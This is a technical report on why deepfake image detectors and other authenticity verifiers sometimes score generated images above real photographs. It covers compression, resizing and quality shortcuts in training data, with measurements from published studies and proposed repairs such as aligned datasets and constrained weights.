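# Verifiers That Score Fakes Above Genuine Items

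## How a verifier scores authenticity, and how a fake can outscore a genuine item

A verifier is anything that scores how authentic or how good an item is. Examples include software that estimates whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator, the face check in a banking app, a language model prompted to grade another model's answers, and a person deciding whether to trust a profile photo. Each should score the genuine item (the real photograph, the live face, the human text, the faithful answer) above the fake, which is a generated or forged item presented as genuine.

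Most verifier mistakes are ordinary, as when a detector accepts some images from a new generator whose output it was not trained on. In a smaller group of cases, the verifier scores fakes above genuine items more often than not. One possible explanation is that the genuine training examples were blurry, heavily compressed or carelessly collected, so the verifier learned a distorted model of genuine items. Testing this explanation requires being clear about what the score means, because several different failures can produce similar results.

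### Classifiers and preference models

The more common kind of verifier is a classifier, which scores one item at a time and compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) define the score C(x) as the probability that image x is AI-generated, with a threshold of 0.5. Most detector papers also use higher scores for items that are more likely to be fake. In this report, a higher score always means more authentic, so their C(x) becomes 1 − C(x).

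A verifier that uses a threshold can make two kinds of error, and people who test face checks count them separately. Liveness detection checks that a biometric sample comes from a live person present at capture. In this field, BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that the system wrongly rejects as attacks, and APCER is the share of attacks that it wrongly accepts.

It is easy to misread what a trained classifier puts into its score. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. A detector first computes an unbounded number, the logit, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If training succeeds and both classes are equally common, the logit is a log-likelihood ratio:

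score for "genuine" = log [ P(x | genuine) / P(x | fake) ]

Both probabilities refer to the training data. A positive score means items like x were more common among the training photographs than among the training fakes, and zero means they were equally common. The score depends on the fakes as much as on the photographs, so replacing the training fakes changes the score of a genuine photograph even if the training photographs stay the same.

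A preference model learns from pairs. Someone compares two images, or two answers to the same prompt, and picks one, and the model has to predict the pick. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p1 / (p1 + p2). Writing each strength as e^r gives

P(x1 preferred to x2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2)

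where r1 and r2 are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. To build such a model, engineers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) is as small as possible on average over the recorded choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sums this up as "logistic regression on reward differences".

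The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a training pair share a prompt. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a preference model has no natural cut-off below which an item counts as fake.

A preference model is called a reward model when its scores are used to select another model's outputs or to train that model. The term also covers some classifiers, such as outcome reward models, which learn from single answers marked correct or incorrect. Language-model judges and people can either grade one item or choose between two.

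### Inversions and the AUC

A genuine item and a fake form an inversion when the fake gets the higher authenticity score, regardless of the verifier's decision threshold. With a preference model, this means the predicted chance of the genuine item winning is below one half.

Almost any imperfect verifier scores some fakes above some genuine items, so a single example proves little. The important measure is the proportion of these inverted pairs, which can be computed from a standard statistic, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against its false alarm rate as the threshold varies. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical tests, also interprets the AUC as the probability that a randomly drawn patient scores above a randomly drawn healthy person. For a verifier, it is the probability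 that a random genuine item outscores a random fake. Ignoring ties, the share of inverted pairs is therefore 1 − AUC.

The metrics review *Deepfake* derives an AUC of 0.5 for a random scorer. At 0.9, the fake outscores the genuine item in one pair in ten, which is ordinary error. Below 0.5, the fake scores higher in most pairs, and a result clearly below 0.5 counts as a measured preference for fakes.

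In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) scored 800 photographs and 100 fakes from each of seven generators. One of their scores, modelled on RIGID, adds faint random noise to an image and passes both versions through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. It then measures how similar the two outputs are, on the assumption that noise disturbs photographs less than fakes. At a noise level of 0.05, the assumption held for five generators, with an AUC of 0.931 for BigGAN. But fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, a related generator, tended to score higher than the photographs, with AUCs of 0.408 and 0.445. The average similarity was 0.9465 for photographs, 0.9568 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.9531 for Wukong.

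With only 100 fakes in each comparison, the standard error is roughly 0.03, so the Stable Diffusion figure is secure, but Wukong's is less so on its own. Zhou and Wang also varied the noise. At 0.01, genuine images tended to outscore fakes from all seven generators. At 0.3, the order was reversed for six of the seven, and the figure for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was down to 0.149. A sign error in the code would have reversed the order for every generator at once. Saving all the images in one format, to remove differences in file history, left the two low figures at 0.400 and 0.436.

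Flawed genuine examples in the training data cannot explain this result, because nobody trained the score on examples labelled genuine or fake. The score failed because it relies on an assumption about noise that holds for some generators but not others. Zhou and Wang hypothesize that Stable Diffusion's images are locally smoother than photographs.

The average over all seven generators was a respectable 0.692, which masks both inversions. The choice of genuine items can mask just as much, so *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) computes a separate AUC for each generator against each of five photograph collections before averaging.

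### Wrong verdicts, weak verifiers and biased verifiers

A verifier can accept many fakes without scoring them above genuine items. Yang and colleagues tested RINE, a detector trained on photographs and on fakes from a single generator, against eight generators. Its accuracy averaged 81.78% and was close to chance on the generator GLIDE, at 53.24%. When they added a constant, fitted on 100 test images, to RINE's logit, the average rose to 97.94% and the GLIDE figure to 97.34%. Adding a constant shifts every image's score equally and doesn't change their order, so RINE had already ranked the images almost correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The same correction left an older detector, CNNSpot, at about 49% on BigGAN, because CNNSpot hadn't ranked those images usefully.

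*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1.43 million images, shows the same gap between how a detector ranks images and how it classifies them. On one recent generator, a detector called DMID reached an AUC of about 0.92, which means it scored a fake as more authentic than a genuine image in only about 8% of pairs. But at the default threshold it caught only 35% of the fakes.

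Yang and colleagues suggest that detectors learn the telltale marks of the fakes they trained on, so when a new generator leaves no such marks, they classify its images as genuine by default. This explains why fakes pass but not why they outscore genuine items, since an image without telltale marks should score about the same as a genuine photograph. For the AUC to fall clearly below 0.5, some feature must raise the fakes' scores or lower those of the genuine items.

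Processing such as compression or resizing can bias a verifier. To test for this, Ricker and colleagues measure how far a given transformation moves each image's score, then average the shifts separately for genuine items and fakes. If the two averages are about equal and opposite, with both classes moving toward the middle of the scale, the verifier lacks robustness, because the transformation has removed evidence and made it less certain about everything. If the shifts do not cancel and both classes move toward the same end, the verifier is biased. They produced such a bias deliberately by training one detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes.

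Some invented numbers show how a bias becomes an inversion. Suppose a genuine photo scores 0.7 and a fake 0.3.

- Lack of robustness: compression moves the photo to 0.55 and the fake to 0.45. The gap has shrunk, but the order is still right.
- Bias toward "genuine": compression moves the photo to 0.9 and the fake to 0.8. The order is still right, although the verdict on the fake is now wrong.
- The same bias, with only the fake compressed: the fake scores 0.8 against the untouched photo's 0.7, and the pair is inverted.

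Robustness tests usually apply the same transformation to genuine items and fakes, so they would cover the first two cases and miss the third. In practice, the two may be processed differently, and a forger can choose whichever processing raises a fake's score.

### Shortcuts

Biases of this sort usually start as shortcuts, which are features that separate the classes in the training data but have nothing to do with authenticity. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions no longer matched the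 shapes. The paper also describes a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and made reasonable predictions from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

An ordinary test set does not expose a shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same coincidence. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, encountered this problem with photographs from marketplace reviews. Their genuine images were in WebP format and their fakes in JPEG. On held-out products, their best model's PR-AUC, a relative of the AUC that suits data with few fakes, was 0.9999, but it fell to 0.7254 after they saved the test fakes as WebP too.

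Their first fix was to convert the training fakes to WebP. This replaced the old difference between the classes with a new one, the traces left by the team's own conversion. The retrained model gave fakes in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being synthetic, and caught about a quarter of them. But its PR-AUC on original files was 0.6732, where guessing would give about 0.09, so although many fakes passed as genuine, they generally did not score as more authentic than the photographs.

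*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by dividing the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks in training, but it carries none in deployment. A predictor that relies on the spurious feature has learned a shortcut. Under this definition, the spurious feature becomes noise in deployment, which moves the AUC toward 0.5 but not below it. For fakes to outscore genuine items in most pairs, the feature's association with the label must reverse in deployment, so that fakes have more of whatever marked genuine items in training, or genuine items have more of whatever marked fakes.

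*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses mathematically why training would settle on a shortcut when better evidence is available. It studies neural networks on a simple artificial problem and, according to its title, shows that the standard training procedure favours the shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. A complicated rule takes longer to write down than a simple one, so it compresses the data better overall only if it describes the data well enough to make up for its extra length. Learning therefore favours the simple shortcut when there are few examples, and switches to the complicated rule once the shortcut's errors have added up over more examples.

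On this account, more data can remove a shortcut if the shortcut causes errors on the training set. Geirhos and colleagues are less hopeful and point out that very large datasets still contain systematic biases. The example below supports their view, since its score is already the best that unlimited data of the same kind could produce.

### A worked example

In a simple model, every item has two properties: its quality q (sharpness, resolution, polish) and the strength t of any trace a generator leaves. Only t has anything to do with authenticity. In the training data, t has mean 0 for genuine items and mean 1 for fakes, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, so the trace is real but weak evidence. The genuine items are degraded, and their quality is normally distributed with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. Quality and trace are independent within each class, and the classes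 are equally common.

The verifier's score is the log-likelihood ratio in favor of "genuine". For two normal distributions with the same spread, this ratio is linear in the measured value, and a trace of t contributes 0.5 − t. Quality's contribution depends on the fakes used in training.

Settings A and B use the same genuine training data but different fakes. In Setting A the fakes are crude, with mean quality 0.2 and the same spread as the genuine items. Quality then contributes 20(q − 0.3) to the score, so better-looking items score higher. In Setting B the fakes are clean, with mean quality 0.8. Quality then contributes −40(q − 0.6), so better-looking items score lower.

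| Item | q | t | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical genuine training item | 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Clean genuine item | 0.9 | 0 | 12.5 | −11.5 |
| Polished fake | 0.9 | 1 | 11.5 | −12.5 |
| Degraded fake | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

In Setting A, a new and polished fake scores 11.5, while a typical genuine item scores 2.5. A genuine item of equal polish scores 12.5, so the verifier ranks the two correctly when their quality is equal. The trace is worth one point and each unit of quality is worth 20, so a fake needs only 0.05 more quality than a genuine item to cancel the effect of the trace.

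In Setting B, the clean genuine item scores −11.5 and a degraded fake scores 7.5. With the threshold at zero, the verifier rejects the genuine item and accepts the fake. In Setting A it accepts both, so someone who looked only at its decisions on genuine items would not notice the error.

On test data like the training data, the AUC is 0.94 in Setting A and 0.998 in Setting B, so neither verifier would have alarmed its developers. If the fakes in Setting A improve to a mean quality of 0.9 while the genuine items stay the same, the AUC falls to 0.002. If the fakes improve only to the genuine items' mean of 0.4, quality just adds noise to the score and the AUC is 0.62, which is poor but still above 0.5.

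The inversion in Setting B is more robust than the one in Setting A. The degraded fake in Setting B has exactly the quality of an average genuine training item, so plenty of training data supports its high score. The polished fake in Setting A is far better than anything in either training class, so its score depends on the straight line continuing beyond the training data. If the spread of the crude fakes doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the line becomes a curve that falls at high quality. The polished fake then scores −6.2 and the typical genuine item 1.7, so the inversion disappears. An explanation of the Setting A type therefore needs evidence of how the verifier behaves on items better than any it trained on.

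A verifier trained on degraded genuine examples, such as poor photographs, learns to treat quality as a sign of authenticity if the fakes in its training data are crude, and as a sign of forgery if they are clean. Knowing only that the genuine examples were bad is therefore not enough to predict which items the verifier will misjudge, or whether it will misjudge any.

The problem doesn't arise if genuine and fake training items have the same distribution of quality, because q then drops out of the score and only 0.5 − t remains. Gushchin and colleagues moved toward this in their benchmark by choosing quality limits so that the real images would not be systematically sharper or more attractive than the generated ones. In the worked example, matching lowers the AUC on familiar test data to 0.76, compared with 0.94 and 0.998 for the flawed verifiers, so a developer who compared the three on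 a benchmark would pick one of the flawed ones. But the matched verifier's AUC stays at 0.76 however polished the fakes become and however degraded the genuine items are, as long as the trace survives.

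## Image detectors that took JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph

Datasets for training image detectors have rarely matched genuine photographs and fakes closely. The photographs usually came from the web as JPEG files, while the fakes came straight from a generator. A detector could score well on such data just by recognising signs of JPEG compression.

### Traces of compression and resizing

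To save an image as a JPEG, software splits it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, some smooth and some very fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result. The table has larger numbers for the finest patterns, so many of their strengths round to zero. At high quality settings people can't see the loss, but software can measure it, because fine detail is weaker and the remaining strengths cluster at multiples of the table's numbers. Saving an image as a PNG loses nothing, so a JPEG photograph converted to PNG keeps its JPEG traces.

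When software resizes an image, it computes each new pixel from several old ones. This leaves traces in the form of regular relationships between neighbouring pixels, which depend on the scaling factor. Many detectors resize every input to one fixed size, so images that started at different sizes reach the network with different traces.

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of problem back to at least 2013, when forensic researchers noticed that a dataset of tampered and untouched photographs used different JPEG quality settings for the two.

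### How GenImage paired its images

*GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the problem on a much larger scale. The dataset was meant to rival ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web photographs. It combined 1,331,167 ImageNet photographs, used as the genuine items, with 1,350,000 fakes from eight generators. Most of the prompts were "photo of" followed by one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the two classes showed roughly the same subjects.

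The photographs and the fakes differed in file format and size. The photographs were JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, and came in many sizes, often around 450 pixels a side. The fakes were PNGs, and each generator had a fixed output size: 128 pixels a side for BigGAN, 256 for GLIDE, ADM and VQDM, 512 for Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 1,024 for Midjourney.

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on one generator at a time. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new images from the same generator, but the average over all 64 pairings of training and test generators was 66.9%. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached 98.2% on Wukong but only 54.9% on Midjourney. Zhu and colleagues concluded that detectors become tied to the generator they train on. That is reasonable, but image size could also explain the gap, since Wukong's images are the same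 size as Stable Diffusion's and Midjourney's are not.

### Tests that exposed the two shortcuts

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, suspected that such detectors were partly detecting JPEG compression. All six datasets they reviewed combined JPEG-compressed photographs with PNG fakes. They reproduced the ResNet-50 results on GenImage and then compressed the test images. Average accuracy over the 64 pairings was 53.91% at JPEG quality 95, where people would notice no difference, and 50.58% at quality 60. The detectors still accepted nearly all the photographs, so they must have caught about 8% of the fakes at quality 95 and about 1% at quality 60.

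Grommelt and colleagues tested real photographs, which contain no generator traces, to rule out the possibility that compression had only destroyed such traces. They ran uncompressed portraits from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, through the detector trained on Midjourney. It accepted 80.45% of the portraits as real when they were PNG files, 94.84% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. The portraits measure 1,024 pixels a side, the same as Midjourney's images, so size may account for some of the rejections of PNG files, but size did not change as compression increased.

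Both tests counted verdicts and did not compare scores, but they still imply some inversions, because a detector that rejects a photograph and accepts a fake must have scored the fake higher. The Midjourney detector rejected about a fifth of the uncompressed portraits. If it accepted nearly all compressed fakes, as the detectors did on average, then it scored the fake higher in at least roughly a fifth of the pairings of an uncompressed portrait with a compressed fake. This inferred minimum is far too low to show that the detector generally scored fakes above real photographs.

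The size shortcut became visible only after Grommelt and colleagues corrected for compression, because the original detectors accepted nearly every JPEG photograph whatever its size. ResNet-50 shrinks its inputs to 224 pixels a side, which reduces a typical photograph by half but a GLIDE image by only an eighth. The retrained detectors did worst on photographs close in size to the fakes they had trained on. The BigGAN detector accepted most photographs but did poorly on those measuring 100 to 150 pixels a side. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because most of the photographs were already about as large as its fakes.

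To remove the compression shortcut, the researchers kept only photographs with JPEG quality 96 and compressed an equal number of fakes to the same quality. Average accuracy rose from 53.91% to 67.17% on test images at quality 95, but only from 50.58% to 55.07% at quality 60. Accuracy was still lower under strong compression, as expected if compression destroys evidence that distinguishes fakes from photographs.

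For the three generators with 512-pixel output, they also restricted the photographs to sizes between 450 and 550 pixels and balanced the subjects. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Even so, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50, and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a newer type of network. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained detectors were tested on fakes compressed to quality 96. Accuracy fell in one case, as the size explanation predicts. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points on Wukong.

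Grommelt and colleagues warn that other differences between real and generated images remain in GenImage. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a different collection of web images from ImageNet, so a detector might still learn to tell the two collections' styles apart. Some generators also deliberately add a fingerprint to their output.

### A controlled experiment with three training sets

GenImage's real and generated images differ in so many ways that the dataset can't isolate the effect of a compression mismatch. Ricker and colleagues therefore created such a mismatch deliberately. They used 1,000 uncompressed, downsized photographs from the RAISE-1k collection and 1,000 images that the generator FLUX had made from descriptions of those photographs. They trained the detector on 800 of each and tested it on the other 200 of each. The detector was a single trainable layer on top of CLIP,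 a general-purpose vision network whose weights stayed fixed.

They trained this detector in three ways:

- **Balanced:** photographs and fakes both went through JPEG compression at random quality settings from 1 to 100.
- **Compressed photographs:** the photographs had JPEG quality 80 and the fakes stayed uncompressed, as in GenImage.
- **Compressed fakes:** the fakes had JPEG quality 80 and the photographs stayed uncompressed.

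They then compressed the test images at a range of qualities and recorded how the scores moved. If S(x) is the authenticity score of image x, and T(x) is the same image after compression, the score shift is

shift(x) = S(T(x)) − S(x)

A positive shift means that compression made the image look more genuine. A class's aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) is the average shift over all its images and then over all quality levels. The overall ATS, which can be at most 2, is calculated by adding the mean shifts of the photographs and the fakes at each quality level, taking the absolute value of the sum, and averaging these values over the levels. If photographs lose 0.3 and fakes gain 0.3, the value for that level is 0, and if both gain 0.5, it is 1.

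| Training set | ATS, photographs | ATS, fakes | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | −0.077 | +0.030 | 0.053 |
| Compressed photographs | +0.489 | +0.571 | 1.059 |
| Compressed fakes | −0.624 | −0.252 | 0.876 |

The balanced detector's scores barely changed with compression until the JPEG quality fell to 10, when the scores for real and fake images moved closer together. Of the other two detectors, one had learned to associate compression with real images and the other with fakes.

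The table also shows, though Ricker and colleagues do not point it out, that the detector trained on compressed photographs gave compressed fakes a higher average score than untouched photographs. Compression raised the photographs' average by 0.489, and scores cannot exceed 1, so untouched photographs averaged at most 0.511. Compression raised the fakes' average by 0.571, and scores cannot fall below 0, so compressed fakes averaged at least 0.571. A difference in averages is not an AUC, so this does not strictly prove that the fake scored higher in most pairs, but it comes close. For the detector trained on compressed fakes, the same arithmetic does not show whether untouched fakes outscored compressed photographs, because compressed photographs averaged at most 0.376 and untouched fakes at least 0.252.

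The bias came from a difference in file history between the real and fake training images, not from poor genuine examples. The balanced detector was nearly unbiased, even though it trained on photographs compressed as far as quality 1, which severely degrades an image. The detector trained on compressed fakes and pristine photographs was heavily biased.

### Why the usual robustness test misses the bias

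When a robustness test strongly compresses every image, the detector trained on compressed photographs tends to accept everything, and the one trained on compressed fakes tends to reject everything. If the test set has equal numbers of real and fake images, both detectors are about 50% accurate. Ricker and colleagues found that the two would look very similar in such a test, despite making opposite mistakes.

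They also tested every combination of quality levels for photographs and fakes. The balanced detector's accuracy stayed high throughout, while the accuracy of the other two depended strongly on the combination.

### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues then applied the method to six published detectors, using the RAISE-1k photographs and matching fakes from the Synthbuster benchmark. The overall ATS for JPEG compression was 1.074 for AIDE, 0.275 for SPAI, 0.184 for DRCT, 0.151 for UnivFD, 0.150 for RINE and 0.075 for B-Free, a detector designed to avoid this problem.

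AIDE, a published detector, has about the same figure as the deliberately biased detector. Compression raised AIDE's scores by 0.547 for photographs and 0.528 for fakes. By the same arithmetic as before, untouched photographs averaged at most 0.453 and compressed fakes at least 0.528. So AIDE also gave compressed fakes higher average scores than untouched photographs.

Yet AIDE's accuracy and AUC both rose under compression. Untouched photographs scored at most 0.453 on average, so many must have fallen below the threshold until compression raised their scores above it. Compression raised the scores of fakes too, but accuracy rose more on photographs than it fell on fakes. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that AIDE was robust to compression, and even improved by it.

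Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE is sensitive to JPEG compression because it relies on frequency information, which compression alters. Its training data may be another reason. Guillaro and colleagues list that data as 160,000 ImageNet photographs and 160,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. This matches one of GenImage's eight parts in source and size. If these were the original files, AIDE was trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes.

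Zhou and Wang found a similar false improvement in a training-free score that measures how well Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can reproduce an image. On original GenImage files, the AUC of one version of the score rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after JPEG compression at quality 50. When they saved all images as JPEGs of quality 95 before this compression, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, nearly all of it from BigGAN's small images. Without the further compression, saving the images this way changed the AUC by about 0.01 or less for every score they tried. For scores that never trained on GenImage, the format mismatch therefore mainly distorted claims about robustness.

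Ricker and colleagues found milder problems with JPEG in the other detectors they tested. They group SPAI with AIDE as biased toward "genuine", but SPAI's averages fit that description less well: compression raised the scores it gave fakes by 0.222 and lowered those it gave photographs by 0.099. UnivFD was only moderately biased but still separated fakes from photographs poorly. WebP, a newer compression format common on the web, affected DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did, perhaps because their training data did not include it. Enlarging an image made UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI score it as more fake. Rotation affected all six detectors, and RINE and SPAI tended to classify fakes as genuine when they were converted to black and white.

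Ricker and colleagues admit that their six detectors, six transformations and two pairs of datasets are not exhaustive, that the test images may have hidden biases, and that they left out the newest generators. Their method also cannot measure biases toward particular subjects, because it needs an original and an altered version of the same image, and changing the subject, for example from a dog to a car, would make it a different image.

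### Detectors that reversed the order almost completely

A table that Guillaro and colleagues compiled for another purpose gives stronger evidence of inversion. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of photographs a detector accepts and the share of fakes it catches, so guessing scores 50%. A detector called NPR scored 0.4% on Synthbuster's Firefly images and 0.6% on its DALL-E 3 images, which means it was wrong about nearly every photograph and nearly every fake.

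Balanced accuracy this low limits how well a detector can rank photographs above fakes. If g is the share of photographs accepted and f the share of fakes caught, then a share (1 − g)(1 − f) of all photograph–fake pairs consists of a rejected photograph and an accepted fake. These pairs are inverted, meaning the fake scores as more genuine than the photograph. Their share is at least 1 − g − f, which equals one minus twice the balanced accuracy. For Firefly, at least 99.2% of pairs were therefore inverted, so the AUC was at most 0.008. For AIDE, which scored 24.8% on Firefly, at least 50.4% of pairs were inverted. In both cases fakes scored above photographs in most pairs, though no one reported the results that way.

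The files' compression history probably explains the Firefly result. Ricker and colleagues left the Firefly images out of their own study because they turned out to be JPEGs saved under the PNG label, while the RAISE photographs had never been compressed. NPR was trained on photographs from the LSUN collection and fakes from the generator ProGAN. Grommelt and colleagues describe the photographs in that dataset as mostly JPEG-compressed and then saved as PNG. NPR's other results fit this explanation. It scored 50.3% on the generator SDXL with the same photographs, which means that it rejected the photographs and caught nearly all the fakes, which were also uncompressed.

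The case is weaker because nobody has re-encoded the Firefly images to see whether real photographs then score above them, and because neither paper explains the equally bad result on DALL-E 3. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different score for NPR on Firefly, 46.5%, so the result may depend on how a team prepares the files or runs the detector. However, the same paper reports that another detector, SAFE, scored 9.9% on DALL-E 3 and 10.3% on Firefly, which implies that about 80% of pairs were inverted.

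### Rebuilding photographs as matched fakes

The most direct repair is to make each fake from a photograph, so that the two differ only in the generator's traces. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, did this after finding a resizing shortcut in the detector DMID. Its training fakes were all 256 pixels a side, while many of its photographs were larger. During training, software cut a random piece from each image and resized it to 256 pixels, which enlarged the pieces of fakes but often shrank the pieces of large photographs. DMID learned this difference, so it scored fakes as more genuine after they were shrunk and photographs as more fake after they were enlarged.

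Rajan and colleagues' fix relies on how latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, make images. These models generate a compact code, which a decoder turns into pixels. The researchers encoded 179,257 photographs and decoded them again without any generation in between. Each copy has the same subject and size as its original and looks nearly identical, but contains traces left by the decoder. Every image from such a generator passes through a decoder, so a detector trained on the copies should also recognise ordinary fakes.

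On images from the generator Playground, after random compression, blurring, resizing and colour changes, DMID caught 24.27% of fakes. The new detector caught 61.25%, or 76.36% when each training batch contained photographs together with their own copies. It also accepted slightly more of the genuine images than DMID did. Matched data helped the detector learn more from a small training set. With 1,000 images per class and a false alarm rate of 5%, the matched approach caught 83.37% of fakes, compared with 46.51% for DMID's approach.

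Another test replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by small computer programs. The resulting detector caught over 98% of unaltered fakes from each of the six generator groups, although it had never trained on a photograph. However, it rejected about 15% of genuine images, compared with under 1% for a detector trained on matched photographs. The genuine examples used in training can therefore be very unrepresentative without making fakes pass, provided that the training fakes match them, but the detector will reject more genuine images.

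Even when trained on reconstructed copies, the detector still took WebP compression as a sign of a genuine photograph, because the copies did not inherit the WebP traces of their originals. It also caught only 9.59% of images from FLUX, or 25.87% with the paired batches, because FLUX has a very different decoder. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) likewise criticizes aligned training in general because fakes from a single source of reconstruction cover too few kinds of traces.

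Chen and colleagues also found that the copies had more fine detail than the original photographs, because JPEG had weakened that detail and the decoder put some of it back. SAFE, a frequency-based detector, flagged 93% of the copies as fake, but far fewer after the team removed only their highest frequencies. A detector trained on such pairs of photographs and copies can learn to treat fine detail as a sign of a fake, which is a milder form of the clean-fake setting in the worked example.

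They therefore copied the finest wave patterns from each photograph into its reconstruction and then blended in some of the photograph's pixels. On GenImage with JPEG-compressed fakes, a detector trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 86.2% for the same network trained on plain reconstructions and 79.0% for Rajan and colleagues' detector. The difference between the first two figures is the fair measure of what copying the wave patterns achieved, because Rajan and colleagues used a different network and different training photographs.

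### B-Free

Guillaro and colleagues, who built B-Free, run the generation process itself rather than only reconstructing photographs. They put each photograph through a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 meant for replacing parts of a picture, but mark no part for replacement, and the model regenerates the whole image with the same content. Unlike plain decoding, this leaves traces in coarse patterns as well as fine ones. They also make versions in which the model replaces one object, and some of these keep the original background pixels. They produced 309,102 fakes from 51,517 photographs. The detector processes large crops and never resizes an image.

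They compared several training sets, all with some random blurring and JPEG compression, on a mix of generators and social media images:

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from text descriptions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Reconstructed by the autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Regenerated from the photographs | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Regenerated, with replaced objects | 98.0% | 92.2% |
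| The same, with more replacements and distortions | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Matching the content raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but AUC by only about one. The detector trained on text-based fakes already ranked most pairs of real and fake images correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The later additions also improved the ranking, cutting the share of inverted pairs from 6.5% to 0.7%. When Guillaro and colleagues retrained RINE, an existing detector, on their images instead of the ProGAN set, its AUC rose from 66.1% to 89.9%.

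Chen and colleagues object that neither B-Free nor plain reconstruction matches the file formats of real and fake images, so a detector could still use JPEG compression as a shortcut. Measurements by Ricker and colleagues suggest that B-Free relies on this shortcut only slightly, since it was the least sensitive to JPEG compression of the six detectors. But its sensitivity was higher on their second pair of datasets, especially for fakes, and it also reacted to shrinking and rotation. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on future generators that work completely differently from Stable Diffusion.

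On WildRF, a set of images from Facebook, Reddit and X, Chen and colleagues list balanced accuracies of about 80% for Rajan and colleagues' detector, 93% for B-Free and 95% for their own. They took the B-Free figure from the B-Free paper and did not run B-Free themselves.

### Ignoring the features of genuine images

Matching works only for known differences. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, tried a repair that doesn't require knowing them. They first explained the WebP problem, which arose because LSUN's creators had compressed its photographs with WebP and then saved them as PNG. Checking the file type alone would not reveal this. Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN and one without it, then compressed only the test fakes. The detector trained with LSUN increasingly mistook these fakes for photographs, and leaving LSUN out reduced the problem.

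Rajan and Lee also found a shortcut unrelated to file formats. The older generator used to train DMID reproduces fine details such as lettering badly, so these details may have become a sign of a genuine photograph. FLUX reproduces them much better. When Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 photographs through both generators' autoencoders, DMID often detected stronger "genuine" features in the FLUX copies. This is similar to the worked example, where the training fakes are crude.

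Rajan and Lee repair the detector by retraining only its last layer. This layer multiplies each of its input features, none of which is negative, by a weight and adds up the results to get a fakeness value. Features with positive weights raise that value, and those with negative weights lower it. After each training step, Rajan and Lee set any negative weight to zero, so traces of WebP or fine lettering can no longer lower an image's fakeness value.

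The scores are average precision, for which guessing would give about 33% on the FLUX test. The repair raised DMID from 57.25% to 99.33% and the detector trained on reconstructions from 80.64% to 90.50%. Both repaired detectors also performed much better with WebP. On photographs in which a generator had replaced half the pixels, DMID rose from 6.13%, close to guessing on that test, to 97.48%. Before the repair, genuine features in the untouched half had evidently outweighed the generator's traces in the other half.

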